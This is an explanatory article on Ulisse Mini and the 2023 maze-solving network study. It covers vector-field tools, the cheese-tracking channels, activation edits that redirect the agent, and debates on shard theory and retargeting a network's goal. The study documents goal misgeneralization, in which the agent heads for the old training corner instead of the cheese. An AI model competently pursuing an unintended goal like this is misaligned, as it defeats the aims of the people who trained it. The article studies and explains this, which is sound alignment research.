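# Ulisse Mini and the maze-solving network: finding and redirecting a learned goal

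## Who is Ulisse Mini, and what was the maze study about?

Ulisse Mini is a programmer and AI alignment researcher who worked on a 2023 study of a small neural network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers found numbers inside the network that track the position of the cheese, and sent the mouse elsewhere by changing those numbers by hand, without retraining the network. The study belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Its area within that field is interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour from its inner workings.

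Mini was a mentee in SERI MATS 3.0, a mentorship programme for people entering alignment research. Alex Turner led Mini's stream, which was named after shard theory, the hypothesis that training leaves an agent with several learned influences on its decisions, each active only in some situations. The group published its first results on the online forum LessWrong on 11 March 2023, in a post titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). A formal paper with further measurements, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), followed that October. Mini is listed first, but four of the paper's six authors (Mini, Peli Grietzer, Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek) share equal authorship. Mini and five others also wrote *Activation Addition* (August 2023), which applied a technique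 from the maze study to language models.

### The network and its training

A policy network takes in an observation and gives a probability for each action the agent could take. Turner's group studied one that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained for an earlier paper, and it was the first network the group looked at. Mini and colleagues say they chose it because it was known to pursue the wrong goal at times, it was big enough to be hard to understand, and people can read a maze at a glance.

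The mazes sit on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The smallest are 3 by 3, with solid wall filling the rest of the grid. None contains a loop or a closed-off island, so exactly one shortest path joins any two open squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At every step the network receives the entire maze as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and it keeps no memory of earlier steps. The mouse can go up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The network has fifteen outputs for these five actions because Langosco and colleagues used one design for several games. In the mazes, two of the moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs do nothing. Turner's group added up the probabilities of the outputs for each action.

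The network turns an image into action probabilities using 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters. Most of the parameters are weights, numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records each filter's response at each position in a grid called a channel. One run of the network from image to probabilities is a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are activations, which, unlike weights, change with every image. The layer the group later edited, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Because the filters work locally, each channel roughly keeps the layout of the maze. An activation near the top left of a channel depends mainly on what is near the top left of the image, so a channel can be viewed as a map.

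Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they lead to reward. They used a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, on 100,000 generated mazes over 200 million time steps. The only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. They trained fifteen networks this way, widening the area where the cheese could appear from the single top-right square for the first network to the top-right 15 by 15 squares for the last. Turner's group mostly studied the fifth network, which was trained with cheese only in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

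### What the mouse does when the cheese moves

In mazes like those used in training, the network gets the mouse to the cheese almost every time. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the same network sometimes takes the mouse to it and sometimes past it, towards the top-right corner. Too little training does not explain this, because when Mini trained a new network under the same conditions, its average reward rose to the maximum of 10 and stayed there.

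In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse's route cannot show which of the two the network favours. The group therefore concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. For the October paper, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and dropped those without a decision square and those whose cheese lay in the old training region. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of the roughly 5,200 mazes that remained.

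In many of the other 29% of mazes, the mouse successfully navigates an unfamiliar layout but ends up near where the cheese was during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Training did little to separate the two goals because the routes to the cheese and to the top right were nearly the same. For the first of the fifteen networks, they were identical. For the fifth, a mouse that stopped on entering the 5 by 5 region would usually have missed the cheese and earned nothing, so going to the corner was not enough for full reward. The network must also have learned something about cheese, and its behaviour in the new mazes supports this.

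The problem matters for alignment because developers mostly judge AI systems by their behaviour on test cases. A system may do well on all of them and still have a goal that leads to unintended behaviour in situations nobody tested. Mini and colleagues give this as their reason for looking for goals inside the network.

### Vector fields and the maze editor

Watching videos of the mouse turned out to be a poor way to learn what it does. The network gives each possible move a probability, and the program picks moves at random using those probabilities, so two runs through the same maze can differ. Viewers also have trouble remembering what the mouse did in which part of the maze.

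Mini proposed drawing the whole policy in one picture. The program places the mouse on every open square in turn, runs a forward pass for each, and draws an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus the probability of going left, and its vertical part is the probability of going up minus the probability of going down. If the network gives right 0.7, left 0.1, up 0.03, down 0.07 and doing nothing 0.1, the arrow is (0.7 − 0.1, 0.03 − 0.07) = (0.6, −0.04), which points almost straight to the right. Together the arrows form a vector field, and following them from any square shows where the mouse would tend to end up.

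Each arrow leaves out some information, because it holds only two numbers, while five probabilities that add up to one have four that can vary freely. For example, a mouse certain to stand still and a mouse equally likely to go left or right both produce an arrow of length zero. The group found that this rarely mattered in practice. The arrows also gave them a quick way to judge any change to the network. They could draw the field before and after the change and subtract one from the other, and the remaining arrows showed where the mouse's behaviour had shifted.

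Turner, Mini and colleagues write that the vector fields "quickly dispelled mistaken ideas" about how the mouse behaves, but they don't list those ideas. In the same post, they admit one mistake of the kind a vector field can reveal. They had expected the network to have two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner, and had dismissed anything else as an exception. But in the maze they used most often as an example, the arrows lead to a spot on the right-hand side, well below the corner region, and the same thing happens in several other mazes. They concluded that the network's goals are richer than those two. They corrected this mistake late in the project, so it may not be one of the ideas that the vector fields quickly dispelled.

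Other vector fields show that the mouse doesn't always go to nearby cheese. In one maze, it stands three squares north of the cheese and still leaves for the top-right corner. The group chose its published examples because they were interesting, and warned that this selection makes the network look more erratic than it usually is.

Mini's other main tool was a graphical maze editor. Turner had built a display of the network's activations that updated whenever someone changed the maze in the editor. A researcher could drag the cheese to a new square without changing the walls and see which activations moved with it. While looking through channels with these tools, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. This was the first of eleven cheese-tracking channels.

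### Who did what

Both publications describe who did what, and their accounts match on the main points. Turner, Mini and colleagues add that Turner, Mini and Grietzer all did some of the coding, theory and data analysis.

| Person | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Ulisse Mini | Proposed and built the vector fields; wrote the maze editor, other maze tools and much of the supporting code; retrained the network |
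| Peli Grietzer | Collected the data and ran the behavioural statistics; found channel 55; suggested that the cheese vector blinds the network to cheese at one location |
| Alex Turner | Proposed and supervised the project; had the ideas for the cheese vector and for redirecting the mouse through channel 55; wrote code and the March post |
| Monte MacDiarmid | Built code infrastructure, including the means of editing activations; gave advice |
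| David Udell | Helped write the March post |
| Mrinank Sharma | Wrote most of the October paper and designed a figure |
| Austin Meek | Ran additional analyses, made figures and helped write the October paper |

The cheese vector in this table is the difference between the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. Turner came up with the ideas for both the cheese vector and the channel 55 edit, the two results that drew the most attention. Mini mostly contributed ways to see what the network did. Mini also gathered evidence that later layers use channel 55 differently from another cheese-tracking channel, and studied how the network's abilities develop over training, work that was still to be published as of the March post.

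### The questions published in advance

On 1 March 2023, ten days before the results came out, Turner, Mini and Grietzer published a list of questions about the network and invited readers to commit to answers. They wanted a record of what readers expected, because people tend to find a result obvious once they have heard it. They had been recording their own predictions throughout the project for the same reason, and they promised to publish the results whether or not their hunches were right.

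A few questions were open-ended, such as how the policy would behave with cheese outside its usual corner, and which features of a maze would sway it. Most asked for a probability:

- Could the team edit activations so that the mouse reached the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without cutting its visits to the top-right corner by more than a quarter?
- Could they send the mouse to a range of chosen destinations, in at least three quarters of random mazes, by hand-editing no more than 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations?
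- Could simple linear models, reading the activations halfway through the network, recover the position of the cheese with more than 70% accuracy?
- Does the network plan towards a single objective, does it have several goals that different contexts activate, or is it something stranger than either? These three probabilities had to add up to one.
- How often does the policy favour the action that leads to the highest reward by the network's own estimate?

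An appendix asked which distances in a maze would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese once the others were held constant.

The exercise was a limited test. The team had finished its first round of experiments before it posted the list, so only the readers were predicting blind. In the comments under the March post, a team member explained that some questions were there to keep readers from guessing the findings, and that the team had no answers to some of them. Turner also tried the channel 55 edit without first writing down a prediction. Still, Turner, Mini and colleagues report that the readers who answered expected what the team came to believe, that the network had not learned one single misplaced goal.

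### Mini's views on alignment research

Mini explained the move into the field in *Finally Entering Alignment*, a LessWrong post written before the maze project. Mini was prompted by a pessimistic essay called "Death With Dignity" and by recent progress in AI, which made Mini expect powerful systems sooner. Most of the post is a list of ways to help. Mini's first choice was to learn machine-learning engineering well enough to work at a safety organisation. The next choices, close behind, were writing clear summaries of existing research, teaching mathematics to engineers, and teaching engineering to researchers, whose code Mini thought was often poor. Mini's work on the maze study fits that plan closely.

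A study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games, encouraged Mini to think that people can hope to understand neural networks. *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* (2022) discusses the study, in which researchers fitted simple linear models to the program's activations and recovered concepts that human players use. A related model of the program's judgement of positions gave values close to the textbook ones for the pieces: nine for a queen, five for a rook, three each for a bishop and a knight, and one for a pawn. Mini took this as relevant to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them. The evidence is only suggestive, because a network may not use a concept that someone can read out of it. Only an intervention, such as the edits in the maze study, can settle whether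 it does.

Mini also wanted to study how networks develop during training. In *Policy Trajectory Visualization* (2023), Mini drew the vector field of one fixed maze at successive stages of training and saw that the network learned to avoid different walls at different times. Mini presented such pictures as a way to start studying training dynamics, which Mini considers important for alignment. In a comment elsewhere, Mini guessed that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the path training happens to take, because an agent's actions shape the data it learns from next, and that supervised learning depends on it much less. Mini was less sure of the claim about reinforcement learning. In November 2023, under the title "What ML gears do you like?", Mini asked readers which detailed causal models of machine learning they trusted and how much evidence supported them. Mini answered with a list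 of theories still to study, including singular learning theory and the neural tangent kernel, two mathematical approaches to how networks learn.

Mini also argued that alignment researchers had neglected the one available example of value formation, human beings, and pointed out that aircraft designers learned from birds even though planes do not fly as birds do. Mini called for real-money prediction markets on alignment questions, large enough for expert forecasters to earn a living. Mini was wary of public campaigning, believing that weak arguments can harden people against strong ones. Mini also objected to talk of a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, because in Mini's view the first challenge is to have a positive effect at all and avoid making matters worse.

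Mini last posted on LessWrong on 19 January 2024, asking how attempts at rational thinking go wrong. No later public work by Mini is known.

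## How was the goal found inside the network, and how far could it be redirected?

The vector fields showed what the mouse did from every square, but not why. The group first probed the inside of the network with the cheese vector. Subtracting it from the activations made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time, but the group still could not send the mouse to a chosen place. Grietzer found channel 55, the first of the cheese-tracking channels, by going through the channels that the vector altered.

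Grietzer checked whether the network used channel 55 by setting all 256 of the channel's activations to zero and comparing the vector fields before and after in dozens of mazes. The pull towards the cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and Turner, Mini and colleagues report no other effect on the mouse's behaviour. One would expect such a small effect if the network stored the same information in several places.

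The group then looked through all 128 channels while moving the cheese around a maze, and picked out eleven whose high values moved with it (numbers 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113). They chose these by eye, so they would have missed any channel that encoded the cheese's position less visibly. The channels they chose could also carry other information.

### Swapping activations between mazes

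The group used a method called resampling to test whether the eleven channels carried anything besides the position of the cheese. They ran the network on one maze and saved the channels' values. Then they ran it on a maze with different walls, overwrote the channels with the saved values partway through, and let the forward pass finish. If the channels depend only on the position of the cheese, swapping values between two mazes with cheese at the same coordinates should change nothing. If the saved values come from a maze with cheese somewhere else, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved there.

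In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues checked whether the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. In 30 mazes, they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, then did the same with eleven other channels picked at random.

| Measure | Values from mazes with cheese in the same place | Values from mazes with cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action at the decision square changed (eleven cheese-tracking channels) | 11% | 40% |
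| Average change in action probabilities (eleven cheese-tracking channels) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities (eleven random channels) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

At the decision square, the cheese's position clearly matters most. The 40% could hardly have been 100%, because the new position may be on the same path as the old one, or so far away that the mouse would ignore real cheese there too. The 11% should have been zero, however, and Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also weakly influence the mouse through something other than the cheese.

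The averages are much less clear-cut. About 70% of the disturbance remains when the cheese stays where it was (0.88 against 1.26), and the eleven channels do worse on this measure than random channels, which were not expected to carry only the cheese's position. Turner found these numbers weaker than the hypothesis would predict. The group offered two explanations. First, they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, so any change to them would have a noticeable effect. To support this, they compared channel 55 with channel 52, picked at random, and found that swapping channel 52 had far less effect wherever the cheese was. Second, they thought an average over a whole maze could hide a large shift at a few important squares. A reader suggested giving more weight to the squares the mouse visits most, but the October paper keeps the plain average and adds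 the count at decision squares.

That count was taken at the place where the cheese should matter most, so it is the most favourable of the tests. But on average, too, moving the cheese made a difference when the group swapped the cheese-tracking channels and almost none when they swapped the random ones.

### Moving the mouse with one number

Turner suspected that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. The simplest version of this edit changes one activation out of 32,768. A researcher picks a destination, finds the matching point in channel 55, sets the activation there to +5.5, and lets the forward pass finish as usual. The program repeats the edit at every step. The group chose 5.5 after trying a range of strengths on one maze. Sixteen activations span 25 maze squares in each direction, so each covers an area about one and a half squares wide.

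Often the mouse heads for the chosen spot and ignores the real cheese, but in some mazes its most probable route does not change at all. The edit works best when the spot is towards the top right and less well lower down. When a reader asked how often the group could send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes, a team member guessed about 50% and 14% respectively, using around eleven edited activations, but had not calculated the rates.

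The group also overwrote the rest of channel 55, which is normally negative away from the cheese, with one uniform negative value. The mouse went to the chosen spots much as before. It was only a little less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the overwriting had erased the positive values there. The useful information in channel 55 therefore seems to lie in its positive values.

Among the other cheese-tracking channels, editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect, but channel 42 seems to steer the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. In March, Turner, Mini and colleagues could not yet explain how the later layers use any of these channels.

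### How far the redirection reaches

For the October paper, Mini and colleagues scored the edits with a measure they call normalized path probability. For each square, they took the shortest path from the start and listed the probability the network gives to the correct move at each step. The score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of making all three moves is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the path's score is the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. Taking the root stops distant squares from scoring badly just because they need more moves. For example, a path on which every correct move has probability 0.7 scores 0.7 at any length.

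The score counts only the direct route, so it is not the chance of arriving. At 0.7 per step, the mouse would walk a thirty-step path without a wrong move about once in 44,000 attempts, but it might still get there after a detour or a pause.

On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gives an average score of 0.647 over all open squares. Editing all eleven channels, with a gentler value of +1.0 in each, raises it to 0.695. This gain compounds over a path. If every step of a ten-step path had exactly these probabilities, the mouse would walk it without error 1.3% of the time with the single-channel edit and 2.6% with the eleven-channel edit. A stronger edit to a single channel did not achieve the same improvement, so spreading the edit across channels helps.

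Mini and colleagues show the unedited network's scores as a coloured map without giving an average, so it is hard to judge how much of the 0.647 comes from the edit. The mouse would head towards many of these squares without the edit. Their comparison of scores with and without an edit to the seven most effective channels is a better guide. That edit raised the score at every distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner.

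The scores fall as the target moves away from that route. They also fall as mazes get larger, although in March the group had thought that size might help, based on one large maze. The edit adds an attraction without removing the network's tendency to go to the top right, and that tendency is often stronger in the lower right of a maze. The group took the cheese out of the mazes for these measurements, so the scores do not show how well an edit can draw the network away from real cheese.

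Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. They are probably right, since they picked the channels by eye at one layer. But part of the gap could also arise because a single high number is a crude imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces, and later layers may respond less to it.

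### "Just Retarget The Search"

The edit resembles a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth argued that with good enough interpretability tools, people could set an AI system's goal directly and skip more complicated alignment schemes. The plan, which Wentworth called "Just Retarget The Search", rests on two premises:

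- **An internal concept of the right target.** The system has learned a concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. This is a form of the natural abstractions hypothesis.
- **A general-purpose search process.** Some part of the system can take in a goal from a wide range and work out how to reach it. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth gives the example of a path-finding algorithm, which can take any start and end point.

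If both hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the goal of the search. This would solve the inner alignment problem of making a system pursue the goal its developers chose, but the developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth did not consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

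The maze network meets the premise about concepts only in a weak sense. It represents the position of the cheese in a form that people can find and change. But the cheese is a patch of colour in its input image, and tracking that is far easier than forming a concept of what a user intends.

Nobody has found a general-purpose search process in this network, and the way the edits fail is evidence against one that takes its destination from channel 55. A path-finding algorithm can handle a destination in the bottom right as easily as one in the top right, but the mouse is much harder to send to the bottom right. The group changed where the mouse went without knowing how the network chooses a route. A later project, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024), suggested that researchers may not need to understand a whole search process to find the goal inside it.

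Commenters on Wentworth's post mainly disagreed about whether trained systems will contain such a process. One argued that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, and that training strongly favours efficiency. A system might therefore spend most of its computation choosing which plans to consider, and compare only a handful. If its goal were changed, it would still generate plans suited to the old one. Another commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would be little use if the aim were to keep as many pawns as possible.

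Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a helpful guide between any two points. The first commenter came to accept that a system could plausibly work this way, but still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training. The maze network looks more like what that commenter expected, because its skill at reaching a target depends on where the cheese used to be.

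*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a more direct test of the proposal, with a similar result. The researcher tried to find and change the goals of a small agent in an open-ended toy environment. The agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, which the researcher could partly redirect, but the researcher found no long-range reasoning towards a goal that could be redirected.

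### A belief or a motivation?

Turner, Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the March post objected that the channel might simply hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When someone moves the cheese, the obvious thing to change inside an agent is that belief, while its goal of reaching the cheese stays the same. If channel 55 holds the belief, editing it could redirect the agent without changing its goal.

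Grietzer answered that several channels encode the cheese's position, and each seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. On this view, each channel starts a separate piece of motivation. Turner defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place in the maze, which depends on the cheese's position if there is cheese. Under this definition, a signal for the cheese's position is part of the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation individually, so it is no surprise if a single channel seems only to encode the cheese's position.

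The commenter accepted that motivations must reduce to simpler parts, but thought the distinction mattered for control. In their view, a false belief would not reliably make a capable agent with complicated plans behave in a chosen way, such as petting every cat in the environment, but editing the agent's values might. Turner agreed, and wrote, "I don't think it's very practical to retarget the search for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities). Turner was more interested in how training builds motivations, and in new techniques for interpreting and steering AI systems.

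The experiments fit the commenter's reading at least as well as the group's. Resampling and the single-activation edit both change where the cheese appears to be, and the mouse responds accordingly. Zeroing channel 55 makes the mouse seek cheese less, but so would making the cheese harder to see. An edit that changed only how strongly the mouse pursued the cheese, and not the network's information about it, would be stronger evidence of a motivation. Researchers still lack an established method for attributing goals to AI agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with analysis of internal representations in an attempt to provide one.

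### Networks with several targets

The maze has only one object to find. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock and summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studies a network that has to find several. The network was trained on Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes. The player must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze network, and plays the game almost perfectly.

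The student put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached. All four objects activated the same channels in the later convolutional layers, in nearly the same pattern over time but at different average levels. The student also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features and can sometimes separate concepts that share a channel, but the objects shared these features too.

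If the level of activation marks the target, shifting that level should change the target. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without any change, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in one late layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, and this crude shift worked much better than steering vectors like those from the maze study. But nobody can tell in advance which shift will select which object.

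The student traced the effect to negative activations, which cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around it rise to nearly zero. Adding a constant everywhere therefore makes the game look further along than it is, which would explain the switch from the blue key to the green. The student is unsure why subtracting leads to the red key, which this does not explain.

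The student also set the activations covering three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is a value these activations normally take, so this test is better evidence of how the network works than the large shifts are. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. The edit therefore controls where the agent goes, not which object it seeks, much like the edit to channel 55.

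These results limit how far the maze findings generalise. Looking for a channel that follows one object worked in the maze network but would have missed the main mechanism in the Heist network. Negative values seemed not to matter in channel 55 of the maze network, but they matter a lot in the Heist network. The thesis cannot establish whether the number of targets causes the difference, because it covers one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in training, and the two networks also differ in size and training.

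Other researchers have found better evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with memory that had been given no explicit model of how the game works. They trained probes, simple models that read a concept out of activations, to predict the routes that the player and the boxes would take. Then they built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the network represent the long route. The agent usually took that route, and the researchers could see its internal plan change accordingly. Edits to the player's route succeeded at every layer tested. Edits to a box's route succeeded less often, but still far more often than edits with random vectors. This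 is closer to the search process in Wentworth's proposal than anything in the maze network, although the edits changed the agent's route and not its goal of solving the puzzle.

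## What decides whether the agent goes for the cheese, and does that support shard theory?

At decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split, the mouse usually takes the cheese if it is near that corner or a short walk from the square. It often passes by other cheese. Turner's group saw this pattern as support for shard theory. The pattern is well established, but it is harder to show that shard theory explains it better than simpler accounts do.

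### What shard theory claims

Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory in September 2022 as an account of how human values form. One of their examples is a baby who drinks juice and enjoys it. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the drink, so similar situations are more likely to trigger them again. The baby now has a juice shard, which affects its decisions when juice is available. If the baby also has a shard for friendly adults, the two may compete, which Turner and Pope compare to bidding. LessWrong's reference entry *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial networks and defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations".

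In the comments under the March post, Turner listed the claims that the maze study was meant to bear on:

- Agents learn several goals, and the context activates them.
- Past rewards predict which goal will be active. A goal should have more influence in situations like those in which it used to pay off.
- Each goal is made of smaller circuits, called subshards, which people can manipulate separately.

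Turner also thought it more useful to see agents this way than as optimising one fixed objective, and that researchers should learn to predict an agent's goals from its training. Elsewhere, Turner described an agent trained in mazes where the exit is red and always in the right-hand half. Turner expected it to learn both to go right and to go to red things, and to do either competently depending on what it saw.

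### Three distances that predict the choice

In 5,239 of the 10,000 runs, the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Grietzer analysed those runs using eleven measurements of each maze. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, some measured in a straight line and others along the open path. The eleventh described where the cheese lay in the grid.

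Grietzer then fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. With three distances x₁, x₂ and x₃, the formula is:

P(mouse gets the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

The fitting procedure chooses b and the weights. A negative weight means a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese. Grietzer used a version that penalises large weights, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful measurements to zero.

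Three distances each predicted the outcome individually, and their effects kept the same sign when Grietzer put them in a regression with the other useful measurements. Using these three, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes left out of the fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%, so using the distances avoids nearly two fifths of the errors that guess would make.

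| Distance | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy of the other two without it | Networks in which its weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, walking | 75.4% | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

The last column comes from repeating the regression on thirteen of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with different cheese regions. The other two never went after cheese outside the corner region.

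The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one example from Turner, Mini and colleagues, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make a two-square detour.

Dropping walking distance reduces accuracy only slightly, but there is other evidence that it affects the mouse's choice. The group edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became much less likely to turn towards it. Because the mouse's moves are partly random, a longer path gives it more chances to go astray, so it would reach distant cheese less often even if distance had no effect on its choice. The group avoided this problem by looking only at the first move from the decision square.

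The March post gave slightly different figures, with 83.3% accuracy against 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". Turner, Mini and colleagues used four factors, and the fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its weight was positive, so the mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was far from that region. They had expected the opposite, because such a choice looks less like the ones the mouse faced in training.

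A reader warned that when measurements are strongly correlated, even the sign of a regression weight can be misleading. Grietzer and Turner checked for this in April 2023 and dropped the fourth factor as a statistical artefact. On its own, the factor predicted slightly less accurately than always guessing "cheese", and its sign depended on which other measurements were in the regression.

They may have dismissed it too quickly. Another reader pointed out that a long walk to the corner should make the corner less attractive, and the cheese more attractive by comparison. The April analysis contains a hint of this. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. If a regression already includes the distance from the decision square to the cheese, adding the distance from the cheese to the corner is therefore equivalent to adding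 the distance from the decision square to the corner. When Grietzer and Turner added the cheese-to-corner distance, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, and the weight was positive. They declined to interpret this because they saw no intuitive mechanism, but the reader's suggestion would supply one.

### Does the mouse respond to how close the cheese looks?

The straight-line distance to the cheese has the smallest weight of the three, but the group's main argument against a simpler account relied on it. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future reward, so a reward is worth less the longer the agent has to wait. If each step reduces the value by 1%, a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. If an agent puts one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and discounts both, its choice should depend on the number of steps to each and not on the straight-line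 distance through walls.

Shard theory allows for such an effect, because nearby cheese was part of the scene when the mouse earned its rewards. Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began, and it was a test for this effect. The group reported a positive result in the summary of the March post, and Mini and colleagues later wrote that visual closeness to cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

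Straight-line distance to the cheese is also the least secure of the three predictors. It has a correlation of 0.886 with walking distance to the cheese, which makes their effects hard to separate. Adding either one to the corner distance raises accuracy by more than four percentage points, but then adding the other raises it by less than one. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer and Turner found that dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. They could not explain this, since their other results held up. The October paper nevertheless reports that its conclusions held on a second batch.

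The evidence from the other networks is mixed. The weight is zero in three of them (those trained with cheese in the top-right 3 by 3, 11 by 11 and 12 by 12 squares) and positive in one (14 by 14). Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so it could easily miss a small effect, and nine negative weights against one positive still suggest that the effect exists. Hand-edited mazes did not settle whether it does, because it is hard to change this distance without changing the others.

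The October paper probably contains a misprint. It gives the weight as +0.523 in a regression on six distances and −0.516 in the regression on three, but the April analysis gives the first figure as −0.523, and the paper itself reports that the sign never flipped.

In April, Grietzer and Turner expressed only weak confidence in this influence, and Turner regretted having made it a headline result. But the case against a simple discounting agent does not depend on it. If the walk to the cheese stays the same, a longer walk from cheese to corner means the corner is farther from the decision square, so a discounting agent should be more willing to take the cheese. The regression that included these walking distances shows this, but it also shows the mouse avoiding cheese that is far from the corner in a straight line. Fixed values for the two destinations cannot explain that second effect.

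### The case for shards

Shard theory explains the corner effect by the mouse's training. The mouse had earned reward only for reaching cheese near the top right, usually after a choice made close by. In new mazes, it pursues cheese more often when the situation more closely resembles those in training. Grietzer and Turner found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth, with no threshold beyond which the mouse stopped pursuing the cheese. They thought the behaviour might be best described as a combination of simple influences whose relative strength depends on the context.

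The evidence for subshards comes from comparing channels inside the network. Channel 42 seems to steer the mouse in fewer places than channel 55 does. Mini also found evidence that later layers use the two channels differently, using integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output. These findings support the claim that the network's cheese-seeking has parts that people can influence separately. They are weaker evidence that context switches those parts on and off, because the group did not know when channel 42 steers the mouse.

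Turner also cited the maze results as evidence against a common view of reinforcement learning, that training selects for policies that maximise reward and the network's other tendencies only decide between policies that earn the same reward. On this view, the network should have learned to go to the cheese everywhere, because going to the corner was not enough for full reward. Turner concluded that it had instead learned several goals, some of which did not maximise reward.

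One commenter asked whether anyone held this view. The commenter argued that if reward took strict priority, networks that memorised their training data would nearly always win, which nobody predicts.

Turner's argument also has a gap, because selecting for reward could produce the behavior he describes. A policy of heading for the top right and taking the cheese once it is near would have earned almost full reward in training, yet it would pass by cheese placed elsewhere in new mazes. Training that selects for reward could produce exactly that policy if the network's other tendencies decide between policies that earn about the same reward. In another discussion, a critic made the related point that several factors can influence an agent's decisions even if it is acting optimally for some reward function. The maze results show that a goal that works in training need not be a single, simple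 one, but they do not show that training failed to select for reward.

### A utility function that might fit

Grietzer and Turner themselves described a single objective that might produce the two strongest effects. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and theirs works as follows:

- The agent gains some value on every turn, and gains more the closer it is to the top-right corner.
- Standing on the cheese's square adds a fixed amount.
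- The agent discounts the future.
- It does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

An agent like this would readily take cheese near the corner, because the detour would keep it in an area it values. To reach distant cheese, it would have to give up many turns near the corner, and discounting over the long walk would also reduce the cheese's value. The agent would have one objective throughout, but it might seem to an observer to switch between two.

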